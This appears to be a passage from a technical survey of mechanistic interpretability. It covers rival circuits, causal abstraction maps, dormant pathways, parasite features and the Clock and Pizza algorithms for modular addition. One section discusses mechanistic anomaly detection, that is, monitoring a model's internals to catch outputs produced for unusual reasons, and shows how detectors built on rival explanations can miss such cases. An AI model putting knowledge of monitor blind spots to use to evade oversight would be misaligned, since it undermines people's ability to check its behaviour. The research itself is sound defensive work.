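$$\text{score}(C) \approx \sum_{e \in C} r_e$$

where $r_e$ is the contribution of connection $e$. To give the right answer, the score only has to stay on the right side of a threshold. GPT-2 has about 32,500 connections in this analysis, so the number of possible circuits is astronomical, and many very different ones will have nearly the same score. Under assumptions like these, the paper proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour.

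This explains why a search returns different circuits, but it doesn't show that the model runs several independent mechanisms, and some of the paper's results count against that. Deleting any two of the three central connections from the full model reduced accuracy to about 31%, although thousands of other connections remained. Deleting the first of the two circuits that barely overlapped reduced accuracy to 46%, although about 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. If the second circuit were an independent route already working in the model, we would expect it to keep giving the right answers. Perhaps both circuits depend on the few connections they share, or perhaps the second works only once the search has removed other connections that interfere with it.

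### Disjoint groups of neurons

Yavuz looked for rival explanations within much smaller groups of neurons. In the earlier Lion King example, copying 12 neurons' activations from a simpler question changed the answer from Scar to Simba. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could try them all. Four neurons were enough to change the answer in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. For some other questions, a single neuron was enough.

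Yavuz then checked whether two groups with no neuron in common could each change the answer. The table includes only questions on which the full group of 12 could change the answer.

| Model | Questions with disjoint groups that each change the answer |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7 of 8 |

These groups need not be separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so whether we find disjoint groups depends on how close the model already was to changing its answer. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin between the right and wrong answers by 0.5. If the margin is 2.2, any five neurons are enough to change the answer, and there is room for two separate groups of five. If the margin is 4.2, it takes nine, and any two groups of nine must overlap. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, but we would find disjoint groups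 only in the first.

The data fit this explanation. Disjoint groups existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and treats the pattern as exploratory. All the groups came from the same 12 neurons. Yavuz judged the disjoint groups by the margin, without checking what the model would write. In the one case with such a check, four groups of four neurons all produced "Simba", but they had two neurons in common.

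### Rivals that predict equally well

Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation. If someone wants to predict a network's behaviour or control it, any explanation that allows this will do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends a similar pragmatic position, on which explanations are simplified models for answering questions about a network. We can write its measure of success as

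$$R(E) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(E),\, q(N)\big)\big]$$

Here $q$ is a question, such as "what is the output if this neuron is off?", and $\mu$ is how often each question comes up. $D$ measures the difference between the answer according to the explanation $E$ and the true answer for the network $N$. Two explanations that each score zero are equally good for that set of questions.

There are good reasons for the pragmatic position. An engineer who wants to change one answer can use either of Yavuz's disjoint groups, and the $2^k - 1$ circuits with copies of p all support the same predictions about XOR. The position also makes it explicit that equivalence depends on which questions $\mu$ contains. The algorithms of Circuit 1 and Circuit 2 are equally good explanations of either circuit if $\mu$ contains only questions about ordinary inputs, but not if it includes questions about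 swapping hidden values.

So rival explanations are harmless only if we know which questions we'll ask. The paper lists the dangers of choosing among them arbitrarily. Explanations that fit the same data may disagree about new inputs, small changes in method may produce different explanations, and having more candidates makes it more likely that one will fit by chance.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a good test of the pragmatic position. It aims to detect when a model produces an output for an unusual reason, even if the output looks normal. For example, a monitoring system might report "no intruder" because the cameras show no one, or because someone has tampered with the recording. The output is the same either way, so a detector has to rely on what happens inside the network. It needs an explanation of how the network produces its output on trusted inputs, and it raises an alarm when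 that explanation doesn't apply.

We can build two such detectors for the network that contains both XOR circuits, one based on explaining its output by Circuit 1 and the other by Circuit 2. The first raises an alarm if the output is on without the usual pattern of p on and q off. The second raises an alarm if the output is on while r and s are both off. Neither raises an alarm on the four binary inputs, where both explanations are perfect.

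Now suppose both inputs are 0.6. Only Circuit 1 responds, with p on and q, r and s off, so the final output is on. The first detector, which is based on Circuit 1, does not flag this input, but the second does. The input is in fact unusual, because on trusted inputs the final output is on only when both circuits are active. Success at predicting the trusted outputs gave no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

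A pragmatist can fairly answer that the purpose has changed, so the questions in $\mu$ should change too. But the new questions are about the internal route, so this reply gives up the idea that ordinary predictive success makes rivals harmless. Running both detectors and investigating if either raises an alarm would also work here. With thousands of rivals, though, some detectors would presumably raise alarms over differences that nobody cares about, and the search for rivals might still have missed the one that mattered.

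A similar problem arises when someone submits an explanation as evidence about a model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from the finding that explanations need not be unique and measures how much this matters in such a setting. It treats Makou and colleagues' result, that different circuits described one mechanism, as the strongest objection to its approach. If all the circuits were interchangeable, a disagreement between them would show only which one the researcher happened to find. But the paper reports that varying defensible choices of analysis produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

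### Criteria that remove rivals

Another response to non-uniqueness is to make the tests stricter, most obviously by trying more inputs. In one set of experiments, researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each to compute XOR, and again found several circuits that were right on all four inputs. They then compared the circuits' raw output scores as well as their final answers, added noise to the inputs, and tried values far outside the training range, such as (0, 10). They still could not tell two of the best candidates apart.

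The researchers had trained that network on noisy inputs. When they trained another without noise, the candidates differed more, but their rankings were inconsistent, with one circuit more robust to noise and another better on inputs outside the training range. Some circuits did better than the full network on noisy inputs. The full network's behaviour between the four training points was partly an accident of training, so a circuit's agreement with it there was poor evidence of whether the circuit was a good explanation.

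Interventions helped somewhat to tell the candidates apart. When the researchers set neurons to values within their normal range, one of the two best candidates predicted the effect on the full network slightly better than the other. More extreme values inside the circuit were less useful because the neurons' activation function flattens out, so most candidates gave the same result. Setting neurons outside the circuit to extreme values changed the network's behaviour for every candidate, so no candidate contained everything that could affect the output.

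The researchers also exchanged activations between two inputs, treating a circuit as one unit and the rest of the network as another. Several circuits scored perfectly on tests of whether the circuit could restore an output or was necessary for it, but only one set of neurons had the highest score on the tests that exchanged the rest of the network. These tests therefore settled the choice of neurons but not of connections, because different sets of connections between those neurons all received the same scores.

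Another common way to break ties is to prefer the smallest circuit, but the result depends on how we define "smallest". *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares several definitions. A quasi-minimal circuit contains at least one component whose removal breaks it. A locally minimal circuit breaks if we remove any single component, but may still work if we remove several together. A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest components of any circuit that works.

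Local minimality can mislead. For example, we can add two units to Circuit 2, $c$ and $d$, that are always 1, and let the output switch on when $r + s + c - d$ reaches 1. Deleting only $c$ keeps the output off, and deleting only $d$ keeps it on. Every unit therefore seems necessary, yet we can delete $c$ and $d$ together without changing the output. Yavuz originally made this kind of mistake by removing one neuron at a time, and later corrected the test to check every smaller subset.

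Even the strictest definition doesn't guarantee a unique answer. In the network with both XOR circuits, p and q form a perfect circuit with two hidden units, and so do r and s. No single unit is enough, so the two circuits tie for smallest.

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the right remedy depends on why there are several explanations. If the evidence can't distinguish between them, as when many probes fit the same data, restricting the permitted explanations can help. But if the network contains several causes that are each enough to produce the output, researchers who prefer small explanations will find one cause and miss the others, and they need more targeted interventions.

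Makou and colleagues note that the direction of an intervention matters. Suppose the network with both circuits receives (1, 0), so its output is 1. If we replace p with its value for (0, 0), the output stays 1 because of Circuit 2. If we replace r instead, it stays 1 because of Circuit 1. But if the network receives (0, 0), inserting the value of either p or r from (1, 0) is enough to change the output to 1. Putting working values into a failing run therefore finds both parallel causes, while putting failing values into a working run finds neither. The reverse is true when the output depends on several components together. Researchers who run both kinds of test can reject the claim that only Circuit 1 matters.

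There is some evidence from language models that stricter requirements make circuits more alike. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* repeated a pruning search with two objectives. When circuits only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair shared 6.4% of their combined connections. When they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the figure rose to 34%, so even the stricter objective did not single out one circuit. The paper attributes the increase to connections that preserve the overall output and have little to do with the task. That may be right, but the looser objective could also be accepting circuits that differ from the model in ways the task doesn't reveal.

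### What may stay undetermined

Some differences between explanations may remain after every reasonable test. Méloux and colleagues compare this with sciences that accept several valid theories of the same phenomena. Classical mechanics is a familiar case. In Newton's formulation, the forces on a ball at each moment determine its acceleration, and we work out the path step by step. In Lagrange's, we consider whole paths between two points and look for one that makes the action stationary:

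$$S = \int (T - V)\,dt$$

where $T$ is the kinetic energy and $V$ the potential energy. For a thrown ball, both formulations give the same path. Physicists use whichever is more convenient, and few would expect an experiment with the ball to show which is correct.

The comparison fits some of the rival explanations of a neural network. No intervention can determine whether we should write a neuron's two states as 0 and 1 or as 1 and 0. Blass and colleagues' argument about algorithms suggests that we may also have some choice in how finely we divide a computation into steps.

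The view that two explanations are formulations of the same theory fits less well when they disagree about what would happen if we changed the network. Researchers can test such disagreements because they can set any activation to any value. For example, they can check whether turning on p affects the output while r and s are off. If the explanations predict different results, at least one is wrong, even if both correctly predict every ordinary output.

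The 159 mappings are harder to classify because each passed every swap in the test. Some may describe the same variable stored in redundant neurons. Others belong to different algorithms for XOR, which can require the network to compute different intermediate values. To decide between the mappings, researchers would need to try interventions the original test left out, or have a reason to reject some of them, as they would for the rotated version of Circuit 2 that seemed to compute OR and AND.

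## How much freedom the mapping may have

One reason to reject a mapping between a network and an algorithm is that the mapping itself performs the computation attributed to the network. A powerful probe can learn a task that the network never carries out, and an alignment map (the function that matches activations to the algorithm's variables) may be able to do the same. Sutter and colleagues studied causal abstraction when the map can be any invertible function, and they describe a dilemma. If researchers allow all such maps, almost any network counts as implementing almost any algorithm, but if they allow only linear maps, such as rotations, they miss any content that the network stores non-linearly.

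The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map. Researchers use one because of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store information in linear subspaces of their activations. There seem to be exceptions. Sutter and colleagues cite work in which language models arranged the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix. So when researchers use a rotation and find no trace of a variable, they have to decide whether the variable is absent or the map was too simple.

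### A map for any algorithm

Suppose that a network solves a task, and take any algorithm for the same task. Sutter and colleagues prove that some alignment map makes every interchange intervention come out as the algorithm predicts, under these conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text, because every text is a finite string of tokens.
- Every layer gives different activations to different inputs.
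- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm a coordinate of its own, in the right order, with at least one spare coordinate in every layer.

They also prove that a transformer with random starting weights meets the second condition with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. The third condition can fail in principle, because a model with a large vocabulary may be unable to make certain tokens the most likely output. This seems rare in practice.

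The proof builds the map layer by layer. Each layer has only countably many normal states, while a coordinate can take uncountably many values, so the map can give every normal state its own number in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole state, so we can work out a variable's value from the one coordinate assigned to it. The spare coordinate preserves everything that later steps might need.

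A swap mixes coordinates from two states, giving a combination that no normal state has. The map can translate this combination back into any activations we like, so we choose activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. We never run out of suitable activations because if some clearly favour an output, all sufficiently similar ones favour it too, so uncountably many states lead to each output.

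We can apply this construction to Circuit 2 with copies of its inputs, where the hidden state is (r, s, a, b). We number the states for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and the map sets all four coordinates to that number. We assign the first coordinate to OR and the second to AND. Swapping OR from (1, 1) into (0, 0) then gives (4, 1, 1, 1). By Circuit 1's algorithm the output should be 1, because OR is true and AND is false, so we translate (4, 1, 1, 1) back into activations for which r + s is above 1, such as (1.5, 0, 0, 0). If we do the same for every other mixture, using different activations each time, IIA is 1, because the right answers after the swaps all come from a table that we wrote into the map.

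Without the copies, the construction fails because Circuit 2 has the same hidden state for (0, 0) and (1, 1), which violates the condition that activations be distinct. Circuit 1's algorithm requires the output to change when we insert the value of OR from (1, 1) into (0, 0), but not when we insert the value from (0, 0). Both sources have the same hidden state, so no map can produce both results. An unrestricted map can't recover information that the network has lost, but a transformer may not have lost any.

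### Learned maps and untrained networks

The proof doesn't show that training would find such a map. To test this, Sutter and colleagues used the small networks on which Geiger and colleagues had tested distributed alignment search (DAS). These networks determine whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Sutter and colleagues replaced DAS's rotation with an invertible neural network whose size they could vary. With rotations, the natural algorithm's IIA was much lower in the third layer than in the first two. With the larger maps, it was nearly perfect in all three. A researcher would therefore reach different conclusions about where the network holds the two comparisons, depending on the kind of map used.

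They then tried an untrained network with random weights. The most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs. The network had not learned an algorithm for the task, so the map must account for most of that score. As training went on, simpler maps also began to reach high scores.

Sutter and colleagues found a more extreme result in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was indirect object identification, and the algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. A non-linear map reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. After training, only the models with 160 million weights or more could do the task. The largest model began to learn it at around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers scored close to 100% before and after that point.

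The linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy over training. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify trusting the linear map on this basis, though they are tempted to. Its IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the map may also have learned part of the task.

The learned maps had limits that the theorem doesn't cover. For the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, apparently because even the largest was too small. The non-linear map also scored badly when the test sentences about indirect objects used names absent from training. It had presumably learned facts about particular names, much as our map for Circuit 2 lists particular inputs.

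### Dormant pathways

A limit to linear maps would rule out such tables, but a swap along a single direction can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that has one input and three hidden units. The following weights reproduce their result:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

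The output equals $x$, which reaches it through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ is disconnected, so its value has no effect on the output. The unit $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output but is always 0. Suppose we swap values along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$, with $x = 1$ as the base and $x = 3$ as the source. The hidden states are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(3, 0, 3)$, and the swap turns the first into $(2, 1, 1)$. The output becomes 3, exactly as if we had swapped $h_3$. A researcher might conclude that this direction carries $x$ to the output, although it doesn't include $h_3$.

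Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the disconnected part of the direction and repeating the swap. Here that leaves only $h_2$, which is 0 for both inputs, so the swap has no effect. They also compare how much the two parts vary across inputs. In this network only $h_1$ varies, which is a warning sign.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model doing indirect object identification. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares two of their figures. Swapping along one direction in an MLP layer lowered the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while swapping all of the MLP's activations raised it by 8%. A dormant pathway would explain this, because source and base agree on the dormant part and swapping the whole state leaves that part unchanged. But the comparison isn't decisive, because a direction that Makelov and colleagues had accepted as genuine also had a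 larger effect than swapping the whole state (*Whose Effect Is It?*).

Wu and colleagues, who had applied DAS to Alpaca, replied in 2024. According to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), they argued that a genuine representation doesn't have to be at right angles to the directions that later layers ignore, so a swap that uses those directions isn't automatically false.

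Circuit 1 supports Wu and colleagues. Its output depends only on p − q, so raising p and q equally doesn't change it. Half of the direction for p is therefore disconnected in Makelov and colleagues' sense. If we remove that half and swap what remains from (1, 1) into (0, 0), the output doesn't change, because p − q is 0 for both inputs. Swapping the whole hidden state doesn't change the output either, but swapping p alone turns it on. Both checks count against p, even though p is the unit that computes OR.

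Comparing how much each part varies works better here, because p − q changes between inputs and $h_2$ never does. A swap along $(1, 1, 0)$ does control the toy network's output, and that effect need not be called an illusion. But it doesn't show that the network itself uses this direction to get from input to output.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* later described the problem in terms of the states that interventions create. Swaps often produce activations that never occur normally. This divergence is harmless if it affects only directions that make no difference to behaviour, and pernicious if it switches on a hidden pathway. In the toy network, swapping only $h_1$ gives $(3, 0, 1)$, which never occurs normally but leaves the output at 1. The state $(2, 1, 1)$ never occurs normally either, but its divergence produces the whole effect.

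The size of the change doesn't reliably show which kind it is. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the source and base states and $d$ is a direction of length 1, the swap adds $dd^\top\Delta$ to the base. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that this added vector is never longer than $\Delta$. In the toy network, the swap moves the state by about 1.4, while the two normal states are about 2.8 apart.

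### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues argue that an intervention can mislead even if it doesn't use a dormant pathway. They imagine adding one neuron to an English language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The neuron is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and no other part of the model uses it, so the model's behavior stays the same on every text. But an alignment map can pick out a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number. If the base is "The man next to the counter" and the source is "The woman next to the counter", swapping in the source's value along the halfway direction passes some of the neuron's difference to the direction for number. This can change the verb from "is" to "are", so the model appears to choose the verb's number by the subject's gender.

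The model uses the direction for number, so this case differs from $h_2$. A discriminative direction $\psi_D$ separates two classes of input, with the activation along it above a threshold $\delta_D$ for one class and below $-\delta_D$ for the other. A steering direction $\psi_S$ controls the output, which shows one behaviour whenever the activation along $\psi_S$ is above $\delta_S$ and the opposite behaviour whenever it is below $-\delta_S$. A parasite feature is a variable that an alignment map creates by joining a discriminative direction and a steering direction that the model doesn't connect.

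It is often hard to show that a model doesn't connect two directions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues look for directions that concern unrelated properties, like a subject's gender and a verb's number, and for cases where moving along one direction doesn't shift the boundary the other sets. They consider these signs generally sufficient for independence, but not necessary.

Their theorem covers all invertible linear maps. If the two directions are at right angles, the swap in their proof is

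$$h' = h_b + \big(\psi_D \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,(\psi_D + \lambda\psi_S)$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source states. It reads the difference between them along $\psi_D$ and writes $\lambda$ times that difference along $\psi_S$. We need a $\lambda$ large enough to push the state across the steering boundary when the inputs belong to different classes, but small enough to leave it on the same side when they belong to the same class. One exists if

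$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}} > \frac{\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_S}{2\delta_D}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the smallest distance between a normal state and a steering threshold, $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest difference along $\psi_D$ within a class, and $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the largest normal activation along $\psi_S$. The directions $\psi_D$ and $\psi_S$ must differ, but they need not be at right angles.

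For example, suppose masculine subjects lie between −1.2 and −1 on the gender direction and feminine ones between 1 and 1.2, so $\delta_D = 1$ and the spread is 0.2. All the subjects are singular and lie between −3 and −2 on the number direction, where the verb is singular below −1 and plural above 1. The left side of the condition is 1/0.2 = 5 and the right side is (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so any $\lambda$ between 2 and 5 will do. With $\lambda = 3$, inserting a woman's value into a sentence about a man raises the activation on the number direction by at least 6, for example from −2.5 to at least 3.5, and the verb becomes plural. Swapping between two women changes it by at most 0.6, too little to change the verb. The condition depends only on these distances, so it can hold even if the model never uses gender to choose a verb.

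A rotation reads and writes along the same direction, so it can't amplify the difference. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, but it needs stricter conditions, mainly that $\delta_D$ exceed $\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_S$. In our example, the genders would have to be more than 4 away from zero instead of 1. Rotations are safer, but they can still mislead. The rotation that made Circuit 2 appear to compute OR and AND also joined the copies of a and b, which distinguish the inputs, to the sum r + s, which moves the output, even though the two are unconnected.

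The proof assumes that the model's ordinary outputs already fit the algorithm, since a swap within a class is supposed to change nothing. An English model's outputs don't fit the rule "feminine subject, plural verb", so anyone could refute that rule by reading what the model writes. Parasites are more dangerous when the algorithm gives the right answers, because reading the outputs can't refute it.

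### Parasites in language models

Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for parasites in trained models using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The map rotates the whole hidden state, then applies an invertible linear function to two of the coordinates. They swapped the first of these two coordinates.

With Pythia-1B, they trained the map to make a subject's gender control the verb's number. This worked in many layers and more consistently than with a rotation. In Qwen2-1.5B, the map multiplied the odds of the intended verb by about 17 in its best layer, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation did about as well as the more flexible map, perhaps because it found parasites too.

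The other experiment tested a plausible claim from a public benchmark for interpretability methods, that Llama 3.1 8B uses a variable for the carry when it adds two-digit numbers. The model gets over 99% of these sums right. In 27 + 64, for example, 7 + 4 makes 11, so 1 is carried to the tens. If the model uses a carry variable, replacing its value here with its value in 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable. The new map succeeded, with the strongest effect in layer 20. Without further checks, this would look like a carry variable that simpler maps had missed.

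Sutter, Yao and colleagues then trained maps in which the same difference between inputs would change the answer by an amount other than 10. For every amount from 1 to 9, at least 96.6% of the swaps had the intended effect. Nobody would propose that the model uses the carry to add 7, since carrying a 1 changes a sum by 10. The success with 10 is therefore weak evidence that the model has a carry variable.

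Because the map has only two special coordinates, they could also draw the whole plane. They moved randomly chosen prompts to points all over it and recorded how the output changed. For ordinary subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B, prompts with singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs. For the carry, sums with a carry were clearly separated from sums without one along one diagonal, but both groups lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The regions that raised or lowered the answer by 10 were separated along the other diagonal. The plane for gender and verb number looked similar. So in both cases the prompts differed along one direction while the output responded to another, and only the swap connected the two.

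Finally, they removed the whole plane from Llama's activations in that layer. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13, so this plane may have mattered a little. But a model that had lost the variable it uses for carrying should get many more sums wrong.

Other parts of a model can compensate for a removed component, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 Small, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a small drop after removal is strong evidence but not proof. The results for other amounts and the geometry are more persuasive because self-repair can't explain them. Llama may still store a variable for the carry non-linearly, but finding it would then require the kind of map that is hardest to trust.

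### What the limits rule out

Researchers can require the mapping to be linear, to work on new inputs, to find something the network depends on, or to keep activations near their normal values. Each requirement rules out some false claims about content but may not distinguish two routes to the same content.

Requiring the mapping to be linear rules out the tables that let random networks pass. It also rules out real variables that a network stores non-linearly, and it does not rule out parasites. It also fails to distinguish circuits that compute the same content by different routes, since a rotation, which is linear, was enough to fit Circuit 1's algorithm to Circuit 2 with copies.

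Generalisation is a good test for maps that have memorised their training data, like the one that failed on new names. But a parasite can pass it, because the two directions it joins are real and also respond to new words. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map on Llama 3.1 8B with one-sentence reviews, so that the topic (food or entertainment) would control whether the model called the sentiment positive. When they tested it on nouns and adjectives that were absent from training, as in "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", the map still made the intended label 37 times more likely relative to the other. Generalisation helps tell two routes apart only if the new inputs make them behave differently. The rotation for Circuit 2 already works on every pair of binary inputs, so holding some back for testing would reveal nothing.

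A necessity test gives evidence against the supposed carry variable. But it can also reject a route that the network uses, if another route takes over when the first is removed, as in the network with both XOR circuits. And it can accept the wrong route. For example, removing the rotated coordinate $u = \tfrac{1}{2}(r + s + a + b)$ from Circuit 2 keeps the output off for every input, just as removing p from Circuit 1 does.

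Requiring activations to stay near normal would exclude some dormant pathways, but genuine swaps also create unusual states. In Circuit 1, for example, inserting q from (1, 1) into (0, 0) gives p = 0 and q = 1, a combination no input produces. Sutter, Yao and colleagues note the opposite problem with parasites, whose steering direction is one the model already uses. The altered state may be common on other inputs, though not on these.

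The table applies several tests to $p$ in Circuit 1, which computes OR, and to $u$ in Circuit 2, which equals OR only on binary inputs. Swaps insert values from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 0).

| Test | p in Circuit 1 | $u$ in Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output after swapping it | 1 | 1 |
| Output after swapping the whole hidden state | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs right after removing it | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
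| Output after swapping only its part along the direction the output reads | 0 | 0 |
| Output after swapping only its part in the units the output reads | 1 | 0 |

The first four rows agree because $u$ and $v$ take the same values in Circuit 2 as $p$ and $q$ do in Circuit 1, and the output combines them in the same way. A test that treats all rotations of the activations alike therefore cannot tell the circuits apart. The last row differs because it treats individual units as special. A single unit computes OR in Circuit 1, whereas in Circuit 2 the coordinate $u$ is the sum of two units and two copied inputs, and without the copies the remaining sum no longer responds to OR.

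Giving units a special status has its own drawback, because a network's variables may lie at an angle to its units, as they did in Geiger and colleagues' small network for AND. To justify relying on units, we would need to know how the network produces their values, for instance that p comes from a unit that switches on when a + b reaches 1. An alignment map for the hidden state doesn't include the steps that lead up to that state.

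No limit on the map would separate the two circuits' output units, since both pass the swap test without any redescription.

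## Networks that do modular arithmetic by different routes

We knew the XOR circuits' routes because we built the circuits by hand. Researchers have had to work out the routes in networks trained to add modulo a number, and they disagree about how many routes there are. Adding modulo $p$ means adding and keeping the remainder after division by $p$. On a twelve-hour clock, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

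In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59, using 80% of the 3,481 possible input pairs. Nanda and colleagues had already described one algorithm, now called Clock, in such networks. Zhong and colleagues argued that some networks use a different one, which they named Pizza.

Both algorithms start from circles. A network learns an embedding for each number, and after training the embeddings often lie on a circle in some plane:

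$$E_a = (\cos wa, \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

The whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. If $k$ is 1, the numbers go round in order, and if it is 17, each number is 17 places further round than the one before. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls this arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues successfully trained had circular embeddings. In others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves.

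### Multiplying or averaging

Clock adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

$$(\cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb,\ \ \sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb) = (\cos w(a+b), \sin w(a+b))$$

The result is the point on the circle for the answer. The network then scores each candidate $c$ by how closely its own point lines up with this one:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer. Attention can supply the products, because a head's weights also depend on the inputs.

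Pizza takes the midpoint of the two points instead. By the standard formulas for adding sines and cosines, the midpoint is

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b) = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The bracket gives a direction at half the angle we want. The factor in front can be negative, in which case the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre. Pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints along one line through the centre, and the regions nearest to each line look like slices of pizza. To find the answer, the network has to ignore which side the midpoint is on and double its angle. If the midpoint is $(x, y)$, it can do both with absolute values:

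$$\alpha = |x| - |y|, \qquad \beta = \frac{|x+y| - |x-y|}{\sqrt2}$$

These work because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ for every angle $t$. With $t = w(a+b)/2$, we get

$$\alpha \approx \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b), \qquad \beta \approx \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\sin w(a+b)$$

and the score for $c$ is

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \alpha\cos wc + \beta\sin wc \approx \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

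The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Two points close together on the circle have a midpoint near the edge, while two nearly opposite points have one near the centre. Clock has no such factor because the product of two points at distance 1 from the centre is also at distance 1, however far apart they are.

The table works through two sums on a twelve-hour clock, with $k = 1$. Both have the answer 1.

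| Step | 10 + 3 | 5 + 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock: product of the points | (0.87, 0.50) | (0.87, 0.50) |
| Clock: score for 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pizza: midpoint | (0.25, 0.07) | (−0.68, −0.18) |
| Pizza: $(\alpha, \beta)$ | (0.18, 0.09) | (0.50, 0.26) |
| Pizza: score for 1 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Pizza's midpoints lie on opposite sides of the centre, but taking absolute values makes them point in the same direction. In both cases 1 gets the highest score of the twelve candidates. Pizza fails when the two numbers being added are exactly opposite each other on the circle. The midpoints for 10 + 4 and 9 + 3 are both at the centre, although the answers are 2 and 0. Exact opposites don't occur modulo 59, because 59 is odd, and numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

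### Measures for telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed to give both numbers equal weight. Both learned to add correctly. When they kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network, its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs, as expected from the Pizza method. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in that one-circle network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. When they did the same to the standard network, its accuracy did not depend on the difference between the inputs.

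They turned these observations into two measures that a program can apply to many networks. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score responds to small changes in the two embeddings. It is the average, over a sample of triples $(a, b, c)$, of the cosine similarity between $\partial Q_{abc}/\partial E_a$ and $\partial Q_{abc}/\partial E_b$. Pizza uses the embeddings only through their sum, so the two gradients are identical and the measure is 1. Under the Clock formula, the gradients point at the angles $w(c-b)$ and $w(c-a)$, so their similarity is $\cos w(a-b)$, which averages to 0 over all pairs.

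Distance irrelevance concerns the score of the correct answer:

$$q = \frac{\text{average over } d \text{ of the standard deviation of } Q_{a,b,a+b} \text{ among pairs with } a-b=d}{\text{standard deviation of } Q_{a,b,a+b} \text{ over all pairs}}$$

If the score depends almost entirely on the difference between the inputs, as it does in Pizza, the numerator is close to 0, and so is $q$. If the score is unrelated to the difference, $q$ is close to 1.

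| Measure | Fixed attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The fixed-attention network fits Pizza well. The standard network fits Clock less clearly, since its value of 0.33 is some way from the 0 that the formula gives. Zhong and colleagues allow for hybrids in which some circles follow one algorithm and some the other.

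To see what determines the choice, they trained networks with attention between the two extremes:

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$$

Here $M$ is the learned attention pattern, $J$ is the fixed one, and $\alpha$ (unrelated to the coordinate above) runs from 0 to 1. At a width of 128, networks changed from Pizza to Clock fairly sharply as $\alpha$ rose. Wider networks needed a higher $\alpha$ to change, perhaps because widening helps the MLP more than attention. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues found a network of width 1,024 with full attention that counted as Pizza on both measures. In another network with full attention, a pattern like Pizza's appeared early in training and gradually faded.

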